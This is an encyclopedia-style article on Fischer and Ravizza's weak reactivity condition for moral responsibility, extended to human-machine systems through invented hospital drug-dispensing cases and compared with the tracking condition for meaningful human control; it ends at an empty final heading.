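# Weak reactivity to reasons in distributed human-machine systems

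## Weak reactivity in a person and in a human-machine system

Weak reactivity to reasons is a condition in the theory of moral responsibility that the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza set out in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). A person's way of deciding is weakly reactive if, in at least one possible situation, it would lead the person to act differently because there was sufficient reason to. Fischer and Ravizza wrote the condition for individual people, but other philosophers have since applied their theory to human-machine systems. These are arrangements of people, software, devices and procedures that together produce an outcome, such as a weapon and its crew or an automated car and its driver. It is not obvious what weak reactivity would mean for such a system, since the reason may be available to one part while a different part produces the outcome.

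### Guidance control

Fischer and Ravizza asked what kind of control a person must have over an action to be responsible for it. In *Precis of My Way*, Fischer (2010) distinguishes two kinds with a pair of examples in which he steers a car to the right and it goes right. In the first, the car works properly and he could have gone left. In the second, the steering has a fault he doesn't know about, and the car would have veered right even if he had tried to turn it elsewhere. He doesn't try, so the fault plays no part in the drive. Fischer calls the power to take the car another way "regulative control", and he has it only in the first example. He has "guidance control" in both, because the car goes right because he guides it there, not because he sneezed or had a seizure. He claims that guidance control is all the control that responsibility requires.

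The driver of the faulty car could arguably at least have tried to turn left, but Harry Frankfurt's examples remove even that alternative. Clarke (2011), in *Omissions, Responsibility, and Symmetry*, adapts one from Fischer and Ravizza. Matthew sees a child struggling in the water and swims out to save him. Had Matthew seriously considered staying on the beach, someone monitoring his thoughts would have made him carry out the rescue anyway. The monitor never has to step in. Matthew could not have done other than save the child, but he seems able to be responsible for the rescue because he decided and acted on his own.

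These cases show why Fischer and Ravizza test the process behind an action and not the whole person. Given a good reason to stay ashore, Matthew would still have swum out, because of the monitor. Without the monitor, his own deliberation might well have led him to stay. Fischer and Ravizza call the process that actually leads to the action the "mechanism", by which Fischer says he means roughly "way". Their test holds the mechanism fixed and varies the reasons. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the imagined scenarios serve as evidence about whether the process that produced the actual conduct was sensitive to reasons. They need not be options that the person had.

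Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, state the resulting definition, that an agent exercises guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. The word "own" excludes cases such as hypnosis and brainwashing. A mechanism becomes a person's own when the person takes responsibility for acting from it, which includes seeing that their choices have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects. Moderate reasons-responsiveness consists of two capacities, and Fischer and Ravizza set a different standard for each.

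### Receptivity and reactivity

Receptivity is the capacity to recognise reasons. Todd and Tognazzini illustrate it with someone who buys a ticket to the Los Angeles Philharmonic for $50. If the buyer, deliberating in the same way, would have recognised a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy, then the buyer's mechanism is receptive in at least a thin sense. But suppose the same buyer would have seen nothing wrong with a price of $6 million. Such a buyer has not really grasped what is wrong with a price of $5 million, and Todd and Tognazzini conclude that, unless some explanation makes sense of this pattern, the buyer is not responsible for the purchase.

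Fischer and Ravizza therefore require *regular* receptivity. The scenarios in which the agent recognises sufficient reasons must form an understandable pattern, and some of those reasons must be moral. Their 1998 book, as quoted in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012), requires that the pattern make sense to an outsider who knows the agent's values and beliefs. The pattern need not be perfect, since everyone misses some reasons.

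Reactivity is the capacity to turn recognised reasons into action. The two can come apart. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compatibilism* supplement, Matilda is waltzing when she hears that her mother has been badly hurt. She sees perfectly well that she ought to stop and help, and she goes on dancing because she is enjoying herself. She has recognised the reason without reacting to it. That one failure doesn't show that her mechanism is incapable of reacting, and the standard Fischer and Ravizza set for the capacity is low. Following Todd and Tognazzini's statement of it, a mechanism counts as weakly reactive when, and only when, some scenario is possible in which:

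1. there is sufficient reason to do otherwise;
2. a mechanism of the same kind is at work;
3. the agent recognises the reason;
4. the agent chooses otherwise, and does otherwise, for that reason.

The ticket buyer meets all four clauses if, at a price of $5 million, the buyer would see that the price is absurd and walk away for that reason. Walking away because the phone rang would not meet them, even if the price tag were visible. Clarke's summary also requires that the actual laws of nature hold in the scenario, which rules out reactions that depend on a miracle.

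Weak reactivity requires only a single scenario, whereas receptivity requires a whole pattern. The difference rests on Fischer and Ravizza's disputed view that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason is able to react to any. Coates and Swenson's case of Marcia shows how easily the condition is met. Marcia is depressed and fails to collect a friend from the airport as she had promised. She would still get off the couch if her apartment were on fire, or if a credible caller offered her a million dollars to go out for an hour. Her depressed practical reasoning is therefore weakly reactive, although it did not respond to the promise.

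Weak reactivity alone does not make Marcia responsible. Her reasoning must also be regularly receptive to reasons and her own, and she must meet any knowledge requirements for responsibility. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, also hold that a person can be responsible for an act without deserving blame for it.

### Why the theory was carried over to machines

The theory entered the study of technology through the debate over autonomous weapons. A weapon that selects its own targets may kill civilians when no commander, programmer or operator had the knowledge and control normally required for blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. Campaigners and diplomats responded with the principle that people must keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had no detailed account of what the phrase meant. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni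 de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) developed one from guidance control.

Fischer and Ravizza had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. They cite work in the philosophy of mind on which thinking and deciding can extend into the tools a person uses, and argue that the conditions for guidance control can then be applied to the person and tools together. They derive two requirements. Tracking, which corresponds to reasons-responsiveness, requires that a system's behaviour vary with the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. Tracing, which corresponds to ownership, requires that a system's behaviour lead back to at least one person who understands the system and their own responsibility for it.

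This literature uses "system" broadly. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, notes that the system for an automated car includes the vehicle, its operators, the surrounding traffic and the legal and political institutions that govern the road. Researchers still use the framework. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) applies it to drivers of partly automated cars, and Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply it to AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision.

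Tracking differs from weak reactivity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a reasons-responsive agent as one who can recognise strong reasons and act on them in a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. This description treats recognition and action together, so it omits Fischer and Ravizza's separate, much lower standard for action and does not address what a system would have to do to meet it.

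### A hospital dispensing system

In an invented example, a hospital ward gets its drugs from a locked cabinet. When a doctor enters an order, software proposes a dose from the patient's age, weight and kidney function. A pharmacist looks at the proposal on a screen and either approves it or places a hold. A written hospital rule requires a hold whenever the patient's record shows an allergy to the drug. The cabinet releases the drug once it receives an approval and stays shut if it receives a hold.

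On Monday evening a doctor orders amoxicillin, a form of penicillin, for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. The software proposes the correct dose for the patient's size. The pharmacist, who has a long queue, approves the order without opening the allergy page, and the dispensing cabinet releases the drug.

Was the process that led to the release weakly reactive? To ask this at all, one has to rewrite Fischer and Ravizza's clauses. The version below is an original construction and a provisional one; neither they nor Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose it. A human-machine system that has produced an outcome counts as weakly reactive when, and only when, some scenario is possible in which:

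1. there is sufficient reason for the system to do otherwise;
2. an arrangement of the same kind is at work, with people, software, devices and procedures in the same roles;
3. some part of the system registers the reason;
4. the system does otherwise for that reason.

"Registers" replaces "recognises" here because the allergy may be recorded in a database that nobody has opened. It is doubtful that storing a fact amounts to recognising a reason, and the weaker word leaves the question open for now.

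The dispensing system seems at first to meet the definition of weak reactivity easily. Suppose the queue is short on Tuesday, and a doctor orders amoxicillin for another patient with a penicillin allergy. The pharmacist opens the allergy page, follows the rule and places a hold, and the cabinet stays shut. The same arrangement is at work, the pharmacist registers a sufficient reason to withhold the drug, and the system withholds it for that reason. The definition requires only one such scenario, so Monday's release came from a weakly reactive system, much as Marcia's broken promise came from weakly reactive deliberation.

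Tuesday is a convenient case, however, because everything in it goes right. Small changes to the story show how heavily the restatement relies on four expressions that cause less trouble when the subject is one person.

It can be unclear whether a human-machine system "does" otherwise. Suppose the pharmacist places the hold, but a nurse in a hurry opens the cabinet with an override key. The pharmacist has done otherwise than on Monday, but the patient still gets the drug. Or suppose the software is changed to propose no dose for allergic patients, and the pharmacist types the usual dose back in. Fischer and Ravizza face a related problem about omissions. In a case Clarke takes from them, John decides not to bother saving a drowning child, unaware that sharks would have eaten him if he had tried. Fischer and Ravizza ask first whether John's staying put came from a suitably responsive mechanism,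 and then whether the result would have changed had he moved differently. It would not have, so he is not responsible for failing to save the child, though he may be responsible for not trying. In John's case, the obvious place to divide the two stages is at the boundary of his body. In the hospital, one could divide them at the software's proposal, the pharmacist's decision or the cabinet door, and whether the system "did otherwise" depends on the choice.

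"Sufficient reason" is unclear in a different way. The rule covers allergies *on record*, and records are sometimes wrong. If a patient's entry is a clerical error, the rule requires a hold even though the drug would do no harm. If a patient mentioned an allergy to a nurse who did not write it down, the danger is real but the rule does not require a hold. One could count as a reason whatever the procedures treat as one, or whatever actually bears on the patient's safety. Baum and colleagues distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations people take themselves to be acting on, from normative reasons, which count for or against an action whether or not anyone acts on them. The pharmacist's wish to clear the queue is a motivating reason, while the unrecorded allergy is a normative one. They also observe that the original framework leaves open which reasons, and whose, a system ought to track.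 An individual's reasons can conflict too, but a doctor, a pharmacist and a hospital manager may each bring different ones to the same order.

The phrase "some scenario" in the definition lets the imagined situation differ from the actual one as long as the mechanism is of the same kind, but it is hard to say what makes two mechanisms the same kind. Fischer relies on intuitions about clear cases, such as the difference between ordinary deliberation and electrical stimulation of the brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he and Ravizza have no principled way of telling one mechanism from another. This problem is worse for a hospital, because its parts change all the time. Tuesday's scenario may involve a more careful pharmacist, a software update or a new alarm that sounds when an allergy is on record. If all of these count as the same kind of arrangement, almost any dispensing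 system will count as weakly reactive, since one can always imagine a better-run version of it. If none of them do, the only scenarios left may be ones with Monday's pharmacist and Monday's queue, and perhaps the system never withholds anything in those.

The phrase "for that reason" matters most in the original definition because it separates the buyer who refuses the ticket over its price from the buyer who stops because the phone rings. Suppose that, in the hospital, the allergy is in the record but nobody opens the page, and the cabinet stays shut because a drawer has jammed. Part of the system had registered the reason to withhold the drug, and the drug was withheld, but not because of the allergy, since the jam would have kept it from any patient. Kozlovski draws the same distinction for systems in general when he contrasts decisions based on relevant reasons with random or arbitrary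 processes. The distinction is harder to apply when a pharmacist places a hold because a rule requires it, without knowing why the rule exists, while the committee that wrote the rule years earlier understood the danger exactly. For the hold to count as the system's response to the danger, the link between the committee and the pharmacist would have to connect the reason to the action, as a single person's understanding does in the ticket case.

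## The view that one possible reaction is enough

Fischer and Ravizza deliberately set a low standard for reactivity. Fischer had first proposed a one-scenario standard in a 1987 essay, "Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility", which later appeared in Polish as *Zdolność reagowania na racje a odpowiedzialność moralna* (Fischer, 2021). In that essay, a single standard covered the whole process, from recognising a reason to acting on it.

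### The 1987 test

Fischer began with a more demanding condition, which he called strong reasons-responsiveness. A mechanism meets it if, were there sufficient reason to do otherwise, the agent would recognise the reason, choose accordingly and carry out the choice. The relevant situation is the one most like the actual one in which there is such a reason. Some people with delusions don't recognise the reason, some people with compulsions or phobias recognise it but can't bring themselves to choose accordingly, and others choose accordingly but fail to act.

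Fischer argued that responsibility does not require strong reasons-responsiveness. Suppose he goes to a basketball game and has good reason to go. If there had been sufficient reason to stay at home, namely a manuscript deadline, he would have gone anyway out of weakness of will. His mechanism is not strongly responsive, yet he still seems responsible for going. Now suppose someone steals a book from a shop, knowing that it is wrong and that the staff will catch him. He already has sufficient reason not to steal and ignores it, so his mechanism fails the strong test in the actual situation. If responsibility required strong reasons-responsiveness, people who knowingly did wrong despite sufficient reason not to would escape responsibility because they had ignored that reason.

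Weak reasons-responsiveness, the condition Fischer adopted instead, requires only one possible scenario, however remote, in which there is sufficient reason to do otherwise and the same kind of mechanism leads the agent to do so. Fischer would ignore the deadline, but he would stay at home if a ticket cost $1,000. The thief's mechanism meets the condition if some incentive would have stopped him. If he would have taken the book even knowing that the theft would cause his own death and his family's, the mechanism does not meet the condition, and Fischer would not hold him responsible.

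Fischer knew this requirement was loose, and he compared it with knowledge. On the theory of knowledge he had in mind, whether someone knows something depends on what they would believe in the closest situations where it was false, so it is not enough that they would notice the difference in a remote one. Fischer accepted a remote situation for responsibility because people can be responsible for actions that fit their reasons badly.

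In a footnote, Fischer credits Ferdinand Schoeman with a case that raises a problem for this loose condition. A man kills passengers on the Staten Island ferry with a sabre, and would have held back only if he had known it was Friday, a holiday. The man seems too irrational to be responsible, but his mechanism meets the condition. Fischer admitted the problem and saw two possible solutions, which were to argue that a different mechanism would operate on the Friday or to restrict the reasons that count. Whiteley (1992), in *The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility*, took the second approach, arguing that the condition was too weak as it stood but could be repaired by limiting the relevant reasons.

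Merely requiring a reaction in more scenarios would not have helped. In notes to a 2005 article, Michael McKenna illustrates a point from Fischer and Ravizza's book with the example of Edwina, who helps a man called Edward. She would have refused only if he had been wearing a Yankees cap, had just been singing a Beatles song or had smelled of garlic. Edwina would react in three scenarios, but her reasons are as strange as the killer's.

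### Why the 1998 book kept the standard for reactivity

In their 1998 book, Fischer and Ravizza dealt with the killer by splitting the test into one part for recognizing reasons and one for acting on them. The killer sees the date as a reason to stop but not his victims' deaths, which is a fault in recognition. Fischer and Ravizza required an understandable pattern of recognition, which excludes both him and Edwina, but they kept the one-scenario standard for action.

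Fischer and Ravizza had a good reason not to require a similar pattern of reactivity. The book thief recognises reasons perfectly well but might go on stealing in the face of many of them, and a rule that he must act on a broad range of reasons could excuse him for being stubborn. But Fischer and Ravizza also had to explain why a single reaction should be enough. They hold that a mechanism able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any. Todd and Tognazzini report that they express this view by calling reactivity "all of a piece".

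The claim is about what a mechanism can do, even if it often won't do it. The idea is that people use the same general ability to act on any reason they recognise. Fischer would stay at home to save $1,000, so on this view he also has the ability to stay at home and finish his manuscript. If he goes to the game despite the deadline, he has failed to use that ability.

Fischer and Ravizza's claim about reactivity does not seem to hold for recognition. Todd and Tognazzini imagine Tony, who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, but there is no scenario in which his mechanism lets him see that yours is. Todd and Tognazzini think he is not responsible for slapping you, even though his mechanism seems to be regularly receptive and weakly reactive. They propose that the mechanism must also be able to recognise the reason that was actually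 present. They don't add a matching condition for reactivity, because Fischer and Ravizza's claim already implies that if Tony can refrain from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her, he has the power to act on any other reason he recognises.

The claim also lets Fischer answer a complaint about fairness. Suppose Brown ignores an incentive to do otherwise and then objects that nobody should hold him responsible, since he could not have acted on it. In *A Reply to Pereboom, Zimmerman and Smith*, Fischer (2006) is willing to grant that Brown could not have acted on it if earlier causes determine everything people do. But he answers that Brown's choice came from a mechanism "keyed to" that incentive, meaning that the mechanism had the general power to respond differently to that very incentive. Fischer requires the action to come from the mechanism that has this power, and he contrasts this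 with R. Jay Wallace's view that a person need only have a general capacity of the right sort when they act.

This is the strongest version of the case for requiring only one scenario, and it assumes that an agent who can react to one reason to act differently can react to any such reason. The imagined reaction is usually to a reason other than the one the agent ignored, such as a ticket price of $1,000. Unless a power to react to the price is also a power to react to the deadline, the imagined reaction gives Fischer nothing to say to Brown about the reason Brown actually ignored. An opponent can accept that Fischer would stay at home to save $1,000 and conclude only that he reacts to large sums of money. Todd and Tognazzini note that commentators, including Derk Pereboom, McKenna and Gary Watson, have widely criticised the assumption.

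### What a reaction that never happened can show

Fischer and Ravizza's use of imagined scenarios can look inconsistent. They hold that the monitor in Frankfurt's examples does not affect responsibility because the monitor never steps in, yet they count a mechanism as weakly reactive because of a reaction that need never happen either. Fischer (2006), in *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, replies that unrealised scenarios matter only because they help specify dispositions of the actual sequence of events. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions, and it can exist even if those conditions never arise. A fragile glass, for example, tends to break when dropped, and it is fragile even if no one ever drops it.

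The philosopher Carolina Sartorio doubts that this removes the inconsistency, and gives an example in *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022). Frank shoots his enemy Furt in revenge, but would have held back if he had learned that Furt had five children who depended on him. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy of his own for similar reasons, but would have fired even if he had learned the same thing. On a theory based on reasons-responsiveness, Frank is responsible but Insensitive Frank is not. Yet both men acted from the same kinds of motive, and they seem to differ only in what they would have done if they had known about the children.

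The article restates the objection in terms of explanation. If a fragile glass falls and does not break, its fragility does not seem to explain why it didn't break. Similarly, a capacity to refrain that Frank never used does not seem to explain why he fired. Frankfurt treated the monitor as irrelevant to responsibility because it plays no part in explaining what the person did. If facts that explain nothing about an action are irrelevant to responsibility for it, Frank's unused capacity should be irrelevant too.

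Sartorio's own solution is to count absences as causes. On her account, the absence of dependent children helped to cause Frank's shot but not Insensitive Frank's, so the two histories differ after all. The article objects that this counts far too many things as causes, since the absence of violent intruders would then help to cause someone's quiet weekend at home.

Its preferred answer draws on David Lewis's account of causal explanation, on which explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which can include what kind of causes it had. Frank fired partly because he believed that Furt should die, and new evidence would have changed that belief. It would not have changed Insensitive Frank's belief, which resembles a patient's unshakable delusion that an impostor has replaced a friend. So when we learn that Frank was responsive to reasons, we learn that a normal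 belief rather than a pathological one helped cause the shooting. The monitor's presence gives no such information about what moved the person, so it remains irrelevant.

This answer suits machinery fairly well. Because the pharmacist would have held Tuesday's order, an investigator can infer facts about Monday's equipment, such as that the hold button worked and that the cabinet would have responded to it. But the answer gives less support to the one-scenario standard. Frank's belief counts as normal because fairly ordinary evidence would have changed it. If only an extraordinary event could have changed it, his one possible reaction would be poor evidence that the belief was working normally.

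### Fred and the fire

Alfred Mele gives an example of such a reaction. Fred has agoraphobia so severe that he has not left his house in ten years, despite his family's persuasion and incentives. He misses his daughter's wedding, but he would have gone outside and attended it if a raging fire had broken out in the house that day, because he fears fires even more than leaving home. Mele stipulates that Fred is not responsible for having the phobia. Fred's mechanism seems to meet Fischer and Ravizza's conditions, but Mele doubts that Fred is responsible for staying in, since only something so frightening could get him to leave.

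Fischer and Ravizza accept the consequence. In their 2000 reply, they say that Fred is responsible for missing the wedding, but that they would not be inclined to blame him. Responsibility, as they use the word, makes a person a candidate for attitudes such as resentment and gratitude. Whether anyone ought to take such an attitude, all things considered, is a further question. They also suggest that a theory of blame could take into account that it takes something as drastic as a fire to move Fred.

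Fischer and Ravizza hold Fred responsible mainly because he differs from people who have no control. He could resist his strong urge to stay in, whereas someone with a truly irresistible urge, or someone whose brain another person is manipulating, could not. They apply their claim that reactivity is all of a piece directly to Fred, concluding that his mechanism can respond even to the reason he actually had, which was the wedding. One scenario is then a natural threshold, because a mechanism that reacts in even one scenario has the power to react, however hard that power may be to use. A rule that required more than one would need a further argument for the number.

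The reply works only if someone can be responsible for a wrongful act without being blameworthy for it. Pereboom denies that this is possible in the sense of responsibility that matters to debates about free will. As Fischer quotes him, being responsible in that sense means that one would deserve blame for the act if one understood that it was wrong. If Fred understands that he is wronging his daughter by staying away, then under Pereboom's definition Fischer and Ravizza cannot call him responsible and deny that he deserves blame. Fischer answers that responsibility is a "gateway" to blame, and that blame also depends on factors such as how a person acquired their values and how difficult their desires were to resist. His example is a woman who kills her husband after years of brutal abuse. He thinks it plausible that she acts wrongly and is responsible but not blameworthy, although he concedes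 that such examples are contentious. This answer lets him keep the one-scenario standard, but being responsible for a wrongful act then implies much less about whether someone deserves blame than people usually suppose.

Fischer later became less insistent on the verdict about Fred. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)* he says that he could accept Mele's suggested stronger reactivity condition, which people with maladies as severe as Fred's would not meet. He pictures "spheres of responsiveness" around the actual situation. A reaction that occurs only in the outer spheres, such as Fred's reaction to the fire, might not be enough for responsibility. Fischer admits that the borders of the spheres may be hard to draw. He also thinks he can keep the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, since someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so in a particular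 context. These positions are consistent, but if Fred has the power to react to the wedding and is still not responsible, then having the power is no longer enough for responsibility. One possible reaction therefore does not show that he is responsible, even when it proves that he has the power.

McKenna likewise proposes a stronger condition for reactivity, though one still weaker than the condition for receptivity. In his notes, he reports Mele's remark that it would be hard to say how much weaker.

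Coates and Swenson treat responsibility as a matter of degree, so they don't have to fix a border. They propose that how responsible a person is depends partly on how similar the actual situation is to the nearest one in which the same mechanism reacts to a sufficient reason. They compare the depressed Marcia with Thomas, who breaks the same promise because a favourite film is on television. A slightly different television schedule might have led Thomas, but not Marcia, to keep the promise, so he is more responsible than she is. Fred would be responsible to a low degree. One scenario in which the mechanism reacts is still the minimum for responsibility, and its distance from the actual situation helps determine how far above the minimum a person is. Coates and Swenson say that judging this distance requires an overall view of which differences matter, and they leave out bystanders such as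 Frankfurt's monitor, who play no causal part in the action.

### A dispensing system that reacts only to fire

Suppose a second hospital has the same kind of dispensing system as the first and differs only in how people use it. The software puts a clear warning on the pharmacist's screen for every recorded allergy, dangerous combination of drugs and excessive dose. After years of trivial warnings, the pharmacists approve every order, whatever the warning, unless the building is on fire. In a fire they place a hold, because a drug that leaves the cabinet during an evacuation may reach the wrong patient. They use the ordinary hold button, which keeps the cabinet shut. One afternoon a doctor orders amoxicillin for a patient with a penicillin allergy. The warning appears, the pharmacist approves the order and the cabinet releases the drug.

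By the provisional restatement, this release came from a weakly reactive system. A fire is a sufficient reason to withhold the drug. During a fire, the people, software and devices keep the same roles, the pharmacist registers the danger, and the system withholds the drug because of it. Fischer considered objecting, in the case of the ferry killer, that a different mechanism takes over. That objection is hard to make here, because the pharmacist still makes the decision and uses the same button. The system does not obviously fail on receptivity either. If a warning on a screen counts as recognising a reason, the second hospital's system recognises reasons in a very orderly pattern but, like Fred, falls short in reacting to them.

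Someone who holds the one-scenario view must therefore say that the second hospital's system is as weakly reactive as the first's. If a system that can react to one reason can react to any, they must also say that the system was able to withhold the amoxicillin because of the allergy, though that premise may not carry over from a single mind to a system built of parts. Their position is not absurd, because the hold button worked, the cabinet would have responded to it and the pharmacist knew how to use it. Had an engineer disconnected the button, no reason could have led to a hold through that arrangement, and the system would have resembled a person with an irresistible urge. The difference affects the remedy, since a disconnected button needs an electrician, while the working system needs better warnings or different habits among its pharmacists.

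Fischer and Ravizza's reply about Fred is harder to use here. They could call Fred responsible and then excuse him from blame because of his phobia. A dispensing system is not an obvious target for resentment, so any question of blame is about the pharmacists, or the managers who let trivial warnings pile up. The weak reactivity of the whole system does not determine how much blame any of them deserves. Measuring how far the possible reaction is from what actually happened would at least distinguish the two hospitals. In the first, a shorter queue might have been enough for the pharmacist to open the allergy page and place a hold. In the second, the nearest scenario in which the cabinet stays shut for a good reason is a fire in the building.

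## The view that behaviour must vary with human reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition is much more demanding than weak reactivity. They wrote with people who commission systems in mind, who would not be content with a dispensing system that withholds drugs for a good reason only when the building is on fire. Their account of human control was meant to be one that engineers and regulators could turn into design requirements before a system did any harm.

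### The machine as part of the mechanism

A person can take part in what a machine does without controlling it in any useful sense. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven mention an operator whose whole task is to push a button by reflex when a light goes on. The operator affects the outcome but has too little information and too few options to steer it. Monday's pharmacist, who approved a long queue of orders without opening the allergy page, did little more than this operator.

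Testing only the human decision or only the machine would miss this problem. Because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven count the machine as part of the human mechanism, they test the whole chain, however many devices and layers of software separate a person from the final effect. In the hospital, the test is whether the outcome at the cabinet door varies with the human reasons that bear on it.

They compare a system that fails this test to a person acting under the influence of strong drugs, a phobia or a neurological disorder. The person's mind still causes the behaviour, but without the rational control that responsibility depends on. In one of their examples, a man with agoraphobia doesn't go out to help someone in the street, although he could do so without serious risk and accepts that he should. His phobia makes helping extremely difficult, and they count this as a failure of reasons-responsiveness.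 Fischer and Ravizza reached a different verdict on Fred, who could leave the house only if there were a fire. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore seem to expect more reactivity than Fischer and Ravizza do, even of a person acting without any machine.

### Nozick's conditionals

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the theory of knowledge in Robert Nozick's *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) to say more exactly what it is for behaviour to vary with reasons. Nozick wanted to explain why a true and justified belief may not be knowledge. In their version of a standard example, someone watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final leaves the room, comes back to see Federer serving for the match, and switches off the television, sure that he has won. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing a recording of the previous year's final. Play later resumes and Federer wins.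 The viewer's belief is true and justified, but it isn't knowledge, because the recording would have produced the same belief even if Federer had gone on to lose.

Nozick therefore required a true belief to meet two further conditions. For a person S and a proposition P:

- if P were not true, S would not believe P;
- if P were true, S would believe P.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that these conditionals concern what would happen in "close" possible worlds, which differ little from the actual one. Nozick also holds fixed the method by which the person formed the belief. Suppose a grandmother sees that her grandson is well, but her family would have told her he was well even if he had been ill. She still knows that he is well, because she would have noticed an illness by looking at him. Nozick sets aside the lie the family would have told, much as Fischer and Ravizza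 set aside the monitor in Frankfurt's examples.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use the conditionals twice, and call the result a dual-tracking relation. A military system that tells a commander whether there are children at a target must indicate children if they are there and not otherwise. The system's behaviour must also follow the moral reasons of the people who use it, so that a change in those reasons that justified a new plan would change what the system did. Applied to the allergy, this gives four conditionals, with the same arrangement of people, software, devices and procedures handling the order in each:

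1. If the patient were allergic to the drug, the system would register an allergy.
2. If the patient were not allergic, the system would not register one.
3. If there were an allergy, the system would hold the order.
4. If there were no allergy, and no other reason to withhold the drug, the system would release it.

The conditionals about holding and releasing must both be true. A cabinet welded shut would withhold amoxicillin from every allergic patient, but also from every patient who needed it. A cabinet without a lock would release the drug to both groups, even though it might kill those who are allergic.

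Nozick applied the idea to action and ran into a difficulty, which *Phil. 169* (2019), a Harvard course handout on his book, explains. The obvious version is that a person would do an act if it were right and would not do it if it weren't. But "right" can mean permitted or mandatory. If giving to either of two charities is permitted, someone who responds perfectly to reasons may give to the second instead of the first. And if giving to the first stopped being mandatory but was still permitted, giving to it would still not be wrong. Nozick therefore used a different sense in each conditional. If the act weren't permitted, the person wouldn't do it, and if it were mandatory, the person would.

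The same fix works for the hospital. The system must not release amoxicillin to an allergic patient, and must release it to a patient who needs it if nothing counts against doing so. Some orders fall between these, and a pharmacist could reasonably either approve them or query them with the doctor. Neither choice should make the system fail the test. Kozlovski argues that accounts of tracking have neglected such cases, where the reasons don't determine a single option.

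### Tracking and weak reactivity compared

Any sufficient reason for the system to do otherwise will serve in the provisional restatement of weak reactivity, whether it is a fire or an allergy. Tracking concerns the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, although Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons those are. When a doctor orders amoxicillin for an allergic patient, the relevant reason is the allergy, so a reaction to a fire would not be enough. Because tracking requires a reaction to the relevant reason itself, it doesn't depend on the disputed claim that a system able to react to one sufficient reason can react to any other.

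Both conditions hold the kind of arrangement fixed, but they differ over which situations count. Weak reactivity allows any possible situation, however remote, whereas tracking depends on the situations a system is likely to meet, which designers can change. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car that cannot deal safely with cyclists could remain under meaningful human control if the road had separate lanes for automated vehicles, because the car would then not need that ability.

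Weak reactivity also requires some part of the system to register the reason, as a separate step from acting on it. Tracking combines the two steps. Kozlovski describes it as identifying the relevant reasons, weighing them and acting on the result. A failure at any of these stages makes the same conditional about behaviour false, so the conditional does not show which stage failed. In one hospital, allergies might never reach the pharmacist's screen, while in another the pharmacists might see them and ignore them. If both hospitals released the drug to allergic patients equally often, their behaviour would track the allergy equally badly, but the first would need a better database and the second a different way of working.

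The definition of weak reactivity excludes accidental reactions with the words "for that reason", which the conditionals leave out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to exclude such reactions by varying the circumstances. They discuss a program that seemed to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without error, but was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow. It would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the animals, it would have to give the right answer across widely varied backgrounds. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, compare tracking to a thermometer, whose mercury moves with the temperature but does not move when only the humidity changes. A tester could likewise check whether the hospital's holds follow the allergy itself or something that often accompanies it,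 such as the ward an order comes from.

The two conditions differ most in how many reactions they require. Weak reactivity requires only one, while tracking requires responsiveness "in a sufficient number of occasions", and what is sufficient depends on the setting. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that a service robot in healthcare should respond more reliably to a person's distress than one in a shop. They also want to allow for machine-learning tools whose outputs are only probable, so they accept that people may have to set a reasonable threshold for reliability. This loosens Nozick's conditionals considerably, so that "the system would hold the order" becomes "the system would hold the order often enough".

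In an invented example, each of the two hospitals has no fires in a year and handles 10,000 orders, 200 of them for patients with a recorded allergy to the drug. In the hospital where pharmacists place a hold only during a fire, the cabinet releases all 10,000. This system's behaviour doesn't vary with allergies, so it fails tracking at any threshold above zero, but it is still weakly reactive because the pharmacists would place a hold if there were a fire. In the hospital where Monday's error occurred, the pharmacists hold 170 of the 200 orders. This system is also weakly reactive, but whether it tracks allergies depends on the threshold, and holding 85% of the orders is plainly not enough for a drug that can kill an allergic patient. Monday's error alone would not show that the system fails tracking, since a system can meet a threshold below 100% and still make a mistake.

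A system that tracks a reason will normally be weakly reactive as well. Weak reactivity requires only one scenario in which the system responds to the reason, and a system that would hold an order because of an allergy meets that requirement. But a system might pass a test for tracking and still fail weak reactivity in at least two ways. One is by coincidence. Suppose all the allergic patients are in side rooms where a weak network signal stops approvals from reaching the cabinet. The cabinet opens for other patients and stays shut for allergic ones, but never because of their allergies. Moving the patients to different rooms would reveal this, so the system passes only if the test covers too few circumstances.

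The other way follows from the suggestion about separate lanes. Suppose a hospital replaces all the drugs in one cabinet with plain gauze, and the lock with a latch that always opens. In any situation that is at all likely, the cabinet should release the gauze, and it does. If tracking concerns only such situations, the cabinet counts as tracking reasons, because none of them contains a reason to withhold anything. Yet it could not withhold the gauze for any reason, so it is not weakly reactive. Requiring a tracking system to respond correctly in unlikely situations too would avoid this result, but then the separate lanes would no longer help the car qualify.

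### Measuring whether a system tracks reasons

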